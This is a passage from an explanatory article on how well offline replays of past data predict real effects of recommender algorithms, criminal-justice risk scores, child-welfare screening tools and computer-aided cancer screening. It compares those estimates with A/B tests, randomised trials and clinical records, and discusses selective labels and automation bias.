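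For choosing between two algorithms, a shared log even has an advantage over an A/B test. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, simulated 10,000 comparisons of two fairly similar algorithms whose true performance they knew. Comparing average rewards in an A/B test picked the worse algorithm 27% of the time, while inverse-propensity estimates from one algorithm's log did so only 9% of the time. Each offline estimate was noisier than the corresponding A/B test average, but the two offline estimates used the same visitors, so a run of unusually eager visitors raised both and largely cancelled out in the difference. An A/B test assigns different visitors to each algorithm, so this variation does not cancel out in the same way. The simulation did not include users who change their behaviour, so it only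 measures how often chance leads to the wrong choice under each method.

### When there are too many possible choices

Spotify's task was fairly easy because the algorithms chose among a few hundred playlists and the team scored each playlist separately. Gilotte and colleagues had a harder task at the advertising company Criteo, whose software fills banners with ranked lists of products. There are about 254 million ways to rank five products out of 50, so the old algorithm will almost never have shown the exact list that a new one prefers, and the weights become enormous. For one past A/B test, the team calculated the ceiling on the weights needed to detect a 1% improvement. It had to be below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

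They chose 100 and compared the offline estimates with the results of 39 live A/B tests. With clipping alone, the correlation was −0.15, and the estimates missed 64% of the real improvements. Normalising raised the correlation to 0.24 and cut the share of improvements missed to 33%.

Ordinary normalisation can still give wrong estimates when clipping affects some customers more than others. In the paper's example, registered customers make up a tenth of all customers. A new algorithm raises their average value from 10 to 12 and leaves everyone else at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the rest, the normalised estimate is 1.8, which is below the old average of 1.9 and makes the improvement look like a loss. Gilotte and colleagues therefore normalised separately for each situation in which an ad appeared.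 The correlation rose to 0.49, and the estimates missed 16% of improvements. The estimates are good enough to help decide what to test live, but not to replace the live test.

Recent results from Netflix are closer to the Spotify end of the range. The Netflix homepage consists of rows of titles, and the staff who curate them want to know how much viewing would be lost if a row were replaced by the next best one. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated this loss from logs with recorded probabilities, using normalised and clipped weights. They compared the estimates with 11 A/B tests in which Netflix had removed rows, and found an R² of 0.82, meaning the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the live results.

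The agreement is strong, but an R² from a fitted line would be just as high if every estimate were double the correct value. Removing a row is also a mild change. Netflix already shows the rows that move up, on a page members know, so the logs contain plenty of relevant responses.

### What randomisation cannot repair

Reweighting can only use responses to items that the old algorithm sometimes showed. π0(a|x) must therefore be above zero wherever π(a|x) is, a requirement statisticians call overlap. If the old algorithm in the three-story example had never shown science, half of the new algorithm's choices would contribute nothing to the sum. The estimate would then average 4.2% instead of 10.2%, with nothing in the formula to indicate the error.

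Overlap fails completely when the old algorithm always makes the same choice for the same visitor, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports severe bias in existing estimators on such logs. Overlap also fails for new products and radical redesigns of an algorithm. In *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, Schultzberg and Ottens (2024) suggest using relevance ratings from human judges or language models in place of the missing user responses. But these ratings are guesses about what users want, so the tester is again assuming how users would respond. Court records similarly lack data on what detained defendants would have done if released.

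A new interface can change how people respond even when the items stay the same. Netflix chooses which artwork represents each title. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) tested a new model for this on a small random slice of traffic with exactly recorded probabilities. The offline estimate showed almost no change (−0.1%) for the tall images that dominated the TV home screen at the time, but a gain of 5.7% for the short panel, a less common format. In a live test across all formats, the model raised Netflix's main measure of discovery by 0.127%.

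Netflix then redesigned its TV home screen and made the short panel the dominant format. A live comparison during the rollout measured a gain of 0.233%, almost twice as large as before, and Kong and colleagues attribute the increase to the change of format. The earlier live test missed this increase, and an offline estimate averaged over the old traffic would have missed it too. Netflix could see the short panel's promise in its logs because the format already existed, but there are no logs to reweight for a layout that nobody has used.

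Users' responses also change over time. In a random log, each person has seen a mixture of items, so there is little evidence of how someone responds after weeks of one algorithm's choices. At Yahoo, counting repeated views once was enough to correct for readers seeing the same story again. No such adjustment would reveal whether readers who get better stories for a month start to pay more attention to the page or get bored with a narrower selection. Short A/B tests share some of this problem. Schultzberg and Ottens recommend running a test for at least a week, because behaviour varies by weekday and the most active users enter first, but a week is still too short to detect slow changes in habit.

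Finally, one recommendation can affect the response to the next, but the estimators treat every visit as separate. Gruson and colleagues made a similar assumption about playlists, whose appeal may depend on what appears beside them, and suggest that this could explain some of the mismatch at Spotify. Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, describe a clearer failure at Criteo, in a system that chooses the layout of advertising banners. For five models, the inverse-propensity estimates of total clicks were within about one percentage point of the live results, although the best model's predicted gain was 1.5% and its actual gain was about 0.5%. The team then trained a model to maximise the inverse-propensity estimate. It showed a clear gain on logged data held back from training, but did not perform as expected live.

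The team suspects that small effects carried over from one banner to the next, though they can't say why this model suffered more than the others. For example, a person who clicks an ad today and buys the shoes has little reason to click tomorrow's. In principle, analysts could reweight whole sequences of recommendations instead of single ones, but the weights multiply. Ten visits with a weight of 5 each give a combined weight of nearly 10 million, and the estimate would depend on a handful of people. To measure effects that build up over many visits, a service generally needs an A/B test that keeps each user on one algorithm throughout.

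## Risk scores for judges and child-welfare staff

A court cannot release defendants at random to collect unbiased data, the way Yahoo picked front-page stories at random. But many American courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used these differences to estimate what would have happened in New York City if an algorithm had chosen which defendants to release before trial. In one simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

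In the simulation, the algorithm made the decisions. In Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin, judges received a score but made the final decisions, and the gains were small or absent. A child-protection agency in Colorado also left decisions to its staff, and children there seem to have benefited even though staff did not follow the scores.

### Outcomes for released defendants only

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, often by setting bail, a sum the defendant must pay to be released. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so "crime" in the main figures mostly means missing a court date.

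Court files lack outcomes for jailed defendants. This is an example of selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only when a past decision-maker acted in a certain way. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that uses bail as an example, points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

Judges see more than the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives come to the hearing, and 6 of them miss their court date. An algorithm trained on these records gives all 100 defendants a risk of 10%, and a replay predicts that releasing the other 40 would lead to 4 more missed dates. If the judge was right to worry about people without family support, the true number might be 16. The reweighting that works for news and playlist logs cannot correct this error, because courts do not record how likely each defendant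 was to be released.

Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by starting with lenient judges. If all judges receive similar cases, the people released by a lenient judge include many whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their outcomes are known. For example, two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss their court date, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. The tester then proceeds as follows:

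1. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by predicted risk.
2. The tester counts the 10 riskiest as jailed, which leaves 80 released, as many as the strict judge released.
3. The tester looks up how many of those 80 missed their court date. If 8 of the 10 riskiest had done so, 10 remain, compared with the strict judge's 14.

The tester doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the algorithm picks additional people to jail only from those the judge released. For the same reason, the method cannot test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. It also tests the judge and algorithm together, since the lenient judge chose the first 10 people to jail. If lenient judges are better at spotting risk, their skill makes the algorithm look better than it is.

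The simulation behind the headline figures needed stronger assumptions because the algorithm ranked all defendants, including those the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the jailed defendants' missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They then checked how the results changed if jailed defendants were more likely to offend than similar defendants who had been released.

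Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. If the tester counts only missed court dates, an algorithm that only tries to prevent them has an advantage over a judge who also worries about violence or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Later work on New York City by the economist Ashesh Rambachan also suggests that some judges simply predict badly. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports his estimate that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct.

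These results do not show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice. In the notation used for the hospital alert, the simulation replaces hT(x, t(x)) with t(x), so the action is always whatever the algorithm recommends. The 24.7% is therefore a forecast for a court that lets the algorithm decide, and it applies to a court that gives its judges a score only if they always follow the algorithm's recommendations.

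### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, a 2025 account of research on the state's bail decisions. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the recommended choice for defendants with low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation.

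About 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were already being released before trial. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that this share would have risen by 37 percentage points, to 100%, if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4 points. The 37-point figure is in effect the result of a replay that assumes full adherence.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which covers more than a million Kentucky cases, Megan Stevenson found that even the small increase in releases after the law did not last, as judges gradually went back to their old habits in setting bail. The increase also came with more missed court dates and more crime by people awaiting trial. The law changed other parts of Kentucky's justice system at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the scores.

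The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Kentucky already had scores before June 2011, and the new lenient recommendation applied only to defendants below a certain score, so Albright could compare how bail changed on either side of that cut-off. She found that the new recommendations increased lenient bail by 50%, although they gave judges no information beyond the score. This suggests that recommendations do more than help judges predict misconduct.

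Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official guidance was to release. A tester who knew exactly how judges use information would still miss this effect, because the recommendation changed the judges' incentives rather than what they knew about the defendant.

Lenient bail can increase by 50% while releases rise by only 4 percentage points. Suppose judges used to grant release without money bail to 20 of every 100 defendants and now grant it to 30. If 6 of the extra 10 would have paid their bail and gone home anyway, only 4 more people are free. Albright's estimate depends on defendants near the risk-score cut-off, and judges may have been easier to sway in those cases than in others.

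Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. A replay of past cases that assumed judges followed every recommendation would have predicted the same bail for both groups at the same risk, so it would have missed the disparity caused by their overrides.

Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges, with a program that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the program cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised the rate of missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The program dealt with less serious cases than the 2011 law, so the results are not directly comparable, but detention fell sharply once nobody could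 override the rule. The New York simulation avoided an increase in missed court dates by jailing riskier people in place of those it released, which the Kentucky program did not do.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies, mainly to identify nonviolent offenders who could serve their sentence outside prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that after the state adopted the scores, sentences became longer for defendants with higher scores and shorter for those with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the final version of the study, again reports no detectable gain in public safety, nor any detectable fall in incarceration.

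Part of the reason is age. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the score. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may agree that the risk is high and still think the sentence is right.

This complicates the comparison with New York. When a judge is lenient for reasons other than risk, a replay that counts only later offences scores the decision as a bad prediction. The replay then overstates how much judges would gain from better predictions, because it counts improvements they would refuse to make even if they fully trusted the score. This is less of a problem for bail than for sentencing, because bail decisions are supposed to depend on what a defendant will do, not on how much punishment the defendant deserves.

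Virginia's judges also varied widely in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it, according to *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges. Even if a tester had correctly estimated in advance how often judges would follow the tool on average, that figure would not have predicted what happened in any particular courtroom.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

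Kentucky and Virginia each introduced their rules statewide, so researchers had to separate the effect of the tool from everything else that changed. The Wisconsin trial, held at bail hearings in Dane County, avoided this problem because the judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. In those cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on facts such as age and criminal record, along with a recommendation.

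Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the trial twice. Their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 76% of cases when the judge had seen it, compared with about 70% when the judge had not. But the shifts towards harsher and more lenient decisions largely cancelled out, and the judge demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way.

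Their second analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), tested whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Because of selective labels, researchers can't see which bail demands were needless, but random assignment lets them compare how often such demands occurred in the two groups.

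Let N be the number of defendants in every 100 who would behave well if released without bail. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so N is about the same in both groups. The number of defendants who needlessly had to post bail is N minus the number who were released without bail and behaved well. Suppose the latter number is 60 when the judge has no score and 63 when the judge has one. The score then reduces needless bail from N − 60 to N − 63, a drop of 3 in every 100 defendants whatever N is. This assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's bail decision.

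By this measure, the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Some of the decisions that shifted towards the recommendations therefore probably shifted towards wrong ones, a form of automation bias. Following every recommendation would generally have given worse results than the judge achieved with or without the score.

The Dane County trial and the New York simulation tested very different algorithms, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system designed for use in many places, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained their algorithm on New York records. They also held the number of people in jail constant, while the Dane County recommendations called for cash bail in more than a third of cases and the judge required it in a quarter. A harsher rule leads to more needless bail and fewer bad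 releases, so its score depends on how the tester weighs the two errors. The trial also involved only one judge and fewer than 1,900 cases, and could easily have missed a small improvement.

### Child protection in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a child-protection experiment in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect. They send an investigator to about 30% of the families, and most of the others never hear that anyone reported them.

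The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. It relies mainly on the family's history with the agency and does not use the new report. Staff could look up nearly all of this information themselves. The score came without a recommendation, and managers encouraged but did not require teams to consult it.

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Households were randomly assigned to have their score shown to the team or hidden, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. When the score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of their discussions.

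To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state. They chose six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment and combined them into an index.

| Outcome | Average per child without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 0.54 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 0.068 |
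| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.14 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.08 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Combined index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The evidence is encouraging but not strong. All six outcomes improved, but no single improvement was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The index was only just significant, and although Grimon and Mills had chosen its components before the trial, they had not specified how to combine them. They found no significant change in repeat reports or foster care placements. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted a similar trial in another agency, which Grimon and Mills cite, leaving it too small to detect effects on children.

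The effect was about the same for children who entered in each of the first three quarters of the sample. It was absent for those who entered in the last quarter, possibly because they had little time left to have a hospital visit. There is no clear sign of the kind of decay that followed Kentucky's law, but 17 months may be too short for it to appear.

### How staff used the score

Staff investigated about as many children with the tool as before, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. In both groups, the chance of an investigation was nearly the same at every score. An analyst who measured adherence alone would conclude that staff had ignored the tool.

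However, they chose different children. Children were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups began with the same average risk. Among children whom staff decided not to investigate, those in the group with the tool later had an index of harm 0.06 standard deviations lower. Since none of these children were investigated, staff had probably become better at recognising which children were safe. The difference is only marginally significant, but a separate measure also suggests that staff chose better with the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6% when it had not.

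The notes from team meetings give some idea of how this happened. When the score was available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody arrangements, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. This fits the finding that nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

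Staff also had good reasons not to send an investigator to every child with a high score. State law limits investigations to allegations that would amount to abuse or neglect, even if the family has a troubled past. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. The score estimated how much danger a child was in, but staff also had to judge whether an investigation would help.

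Grimon and Mills could not rule out that the score worked partly by reminding staff to think about the family's past, regardless of the number shown. When staff tried to look up a score but a temporary fault hid it, outcomes resembled those in the group without the tool, so the reminder alone was probably not enough to change them.

### Staff with the tool compared with the algorithm alone

Someone testing this tool only on past records would reasonably recommend requiring staff to investigate every child with a score of 20. In the group without the tool, children with that score whom staff did not investigate later had an index of harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. In the group with the tool, the figure for such children was only about 0.1, even though staff did not investigate more high-scoring children overall. Staff with the tool chose better among children with the same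 score, which achieved most of the benefit that a mandatory rule seemed to offer. The improvement at this score is uncertain (p = 0.07).

Grimon and Mills also simulated an algorithm that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. Selective labels are less of a problem here than in court, because hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. The missing information is how an investigation would have changed what happened to a child. Grimon and Mills took the records of the group without the tool and calculated a best case for the algorithm:

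- Where staff and the algorithm agreed, they used the harm that actually occurred.
- Where staff investigated but the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- Where the algorithm would have investigated but staff did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that occurred, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

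Children whose cases went to staff with the tool did better than in the simulated algorithm's best case, unless an investigation lowers the index by about one standard deviation or more. That would be a very large effect, since children who went into foster care during the trial differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. However, the gap between staff with the tool and the algorithm is within the margin of error, so the simulation does not prove that the staff did better, though it gives no reason to replace them.

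Using the algorithm alone would also have spread investigations less evenly, with significantly more Hispanic and low-income children investigated than when staff decided on their own. There was no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm. The tool may also have corrected a disparity in staff decisions, since staff without it investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and the rates were similar once staff had the tool. The size of this change is very uncertain because the whole sample included only about 170 Black children.

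Several features of the Colorado system may explain why staff got more from their score than judges did. The staff discussed each case in a group, and their training included examples in which the score would mislead them. They also knew that the score left out the new report, so they could tell what information they had to add. Grimon and Mills think this last feature may have been essential and suggest that giving an algorithm more data does not always help the people who use it. The trial did not compare versions of the tool, so this remains a hypothesis.

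## Computer-aided cancer screening

A cancer that a doctor overlooks usually comes to light later, whereas courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Developers of screening software can therefore run it on the earlier image and check whether it marks the right spot. These tests supported the first such product for mammograms (breast X-rays), which the United States approved in 1998. Clinics had used the software on millions of mammograms by the time large studies of everyday practice found no benefit. Newer software did much better in a Swedish trial, but the trial also changed how radiologists divided their work. A study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors may find less on their own once they are used to the software, which would make the software look better in a trial than it is.

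### Cancers that radiologists had missed

The 1998 product, ImageChecker, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the marks, then switches them on and checks for overlooked areas. The FDA (1998), which approves medical devices in the United States, announced that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists overlook visible signs of cancer in about half of the 20 cases they miss, while the other half look benign. To detect eight more cancers, radiologists using the software would have to catch most of the ten they had overlooked.

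For *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne (2000) collected earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of the earlier mammograms should have led to further tests, and the software marked the cancer on 89 of these, or 77%. If the 427 cancers count as found and the 115 as missed, radiologists caught 79% of cancers. They would have caught 95% if they had acted on all 89 marks. This estimate, like the forecast of 98 patients in the hospital example, depends on people heeding every correct flag and searching as carefully as before.

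Later tests used similar reasoning. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) reported that the software marked 71% of cancers that two readers had missed. This result came from running the software on old mammograms, so it measured how many cancers radiologists could have found, not the increase in detection that the headline claims.

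Results were more mixed in a test with radiologists. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms with and without software. Thirty-one were from women whose cancer appeared after a negative screening. With the software, radiologists identified cancer in 42% of readings of these 31 mammograms, up from 32%. But they also recalled healthy women for further tests in 24% of readings, up from 17%. The software had marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered clearly overlooked, and it had also marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women. The radiologists may also have taken the marks more seriously than they would at work, because a quarter of the women had cancer, compared with about 5 in 1,000 at an ordinary screening.

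### Results in American clinics

Two large sets of American records show how computer-aided screening worked in practice. The first covers 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of these facilities introduced ImageChecker during the period, so researchers could compare their results before and after. The second covers 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists, some of whom had such software.

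In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged suspicious, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared. The first two columns come from the seven facilities.

| | 1998–2002, before software | 1998–2002, with software | 2003–2009, no software | 2003–2009, with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
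| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

The earlier records clearly show harm, as recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth. The evidence on the promised benefit is weaker, because only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with the software. Its true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, a range that includes both no improvement and the FDA's figure of 88%.

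The later records include 3,159 cancers, enough to rule out a gain close to eight points. Sensitivity was two points lower with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This result is worrying because it compares the same radiologists, but the mammograms were not assigned at random, and radiologists may have used the software more for difficult cases.

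Radiologists using the software found more ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms in the later records, compared with 0.9 without it). This condition often shows up as specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking. But some of these cases would never become dangerous, and the software did not increase detection of invasive cancer.

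The rise in false alarms seems to have faded over time. NEJM Clinician reports that in a third analysis, of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, recalls rose only from 8.4% to 8.9% at facilities that adopted the software, with no change in sensitivity. In the 2003–2009 records, there was no increase. The facilities, patients and software versions differed, but radiologists may also have learned to dismiss the marks. If they came to ignore nearly all of them, that would explain why both the harm and the hoped-for benefit disappeared.

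Radiologists began adopting the software before these results were available. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The estimated national cost later exceeded $400 million a year.

### Thousands of marks for one extra cancer

Suppose that 1,000 women come for screening, five have cancer, and a radiologist working alone finds four of the cancers. If the software averages 2.8 marks per woman, as in the 2003 test with 19 radiologists, it makes 2,800 marks in total. Even if it marks all five cancers, the radiologist must act on one mark and dismiss nearly 2,800 others to find the one that was missed.

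If the radiologist wrongly acts on 1% of the false marks, about 28 healthy women will have further tests. This is close to the increase at the seven facilities, where recalls rose by 31 per 1,000 women, or almost a third. Recalls could have risen this much even if radiologists there judged about 99% of the false marks correctly. After dismissing hundreds of marks in a row, a radiologist may also dismiss a mark on a real cancer, much as hospital staff with alert fatigue ignore correct alerts.

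A test that uses only mammograms with a known cancer leaves out this part of the work. Burhenne's study did measure recalls, by following 14 radiologists before and after they got the software. Their recall rate did not increase (8.3% before and 7.6% after), but their results were evidently a poor guide to what happened at the seven facilities.

### When the software is wrong

Software that marks most cancers can still do harm if radiologists miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. In an experiment described by Patient Care Online, radiologists identified 83.1% of the visible masses that the software had marked, compared with 82.7% without it. For cancers it had left unmarked, their detection rate fell from 37.4% to 30.1%. With effects of that size, the software would have to mark about 95% of such cancers to avoid net harm.

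The reading order described by the FDA should prevent this, because marks that appear after a full reading can only add to what the radiologist has found. But radiologists know the marks are coming, so they may search less carefully the first time. They may also dismiss an area they found suspicious when the software doesn't mark it.

Psychologists had already observed both kinds of error in aviation. Automation bias was first described there, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had student volunteers monitor gauges in a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events needing a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Students with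 the aid also often followed its instructions when other instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

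| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Differences between the mammograms may explain some of the gap between the columns. A rating could also count as wrong without the radiologist missing a cancer, and no patient's health was at stake. But the gap is probably too large for these caveats to explain all of it.

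Very experienced readers were not misled in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine people reading brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so the different result may be due to who took part. Across the experiments, the least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead.

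A replay of past cases that assumes people follow only the tool's correct outputs misses some of the harm, because it counts a wrong output as harmless whenever the doctor originally got the case right. To estimate the effect of the tool's errors, the tester needs to know how often people follow wrong outputs, which depends on who is reading the scans and how much they have come to trust the tool.

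### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's public screening program. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in many European programs. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

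The first analysis, of 80,033 women, was mainly a safety check. With AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. The reading rule accounts for nearly all of that reduction. If a tenth of women get a score of 10, radiologists do 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction.

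Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help patients, because some of those cancers might never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the control group's 1.76. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to do, but it does not prove a reduction.

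Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated it as

sensitivity = (cancers found at screening) ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78%, which is more than half of the gain. The AI group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. According to the position paper, these extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If the AI did find cancers early, the women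 in that group should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

### Why MASAI went better

Better software is probably part of the answer. Transpara uses a neural network trained on many mammograms to recognise cancer, and its top score is much stronger evidence of cancer than an ImageChecker mark. On stored Norwegian mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Suppose that five of 1,000 women have cancer and 100 of the 1,000 get a 10. About one in 23 of those 100 women would have cancer, compared with one in 1,400 of the rest. At ImageChecker's rate of 2.8 marks per woman, at most about one mark in 560 would point to a cancer. Radiologists therefore have good reason to look closely at a mammogram with a score of 10.

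The software also had a different role in MASAI. ImageChecker added marks to every mammogram for the radiologist to evaluate. In MASAI, the software's score determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, so the second reading went to the women most likely to have cancer. If radiologists became less careful with low-scoring mammograms, they would miss few cancers because few of those women had cancer. The trial tested the software and the new reading rule together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

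A British trial suggests that the software's role matters even with older systems. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one radiologist with software found 198 of 227 cancers and two radiologists without it found 199. Recall rates were slightly higher with the software, at 3.9% against 3.4%. The software seemed able to replace a second reader, although it brought no benefit in American clinics, where it assisted a single reader. These results are hard to reconcile because two readers normally find more cancers than one does, but only the British trial was randomised.

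In another arrangement, used in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD and described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI gave a mammogram a risk score above a set threshold, it went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI cannot affect the first readings, but people in the discussion still have to decide whether to accept its result.

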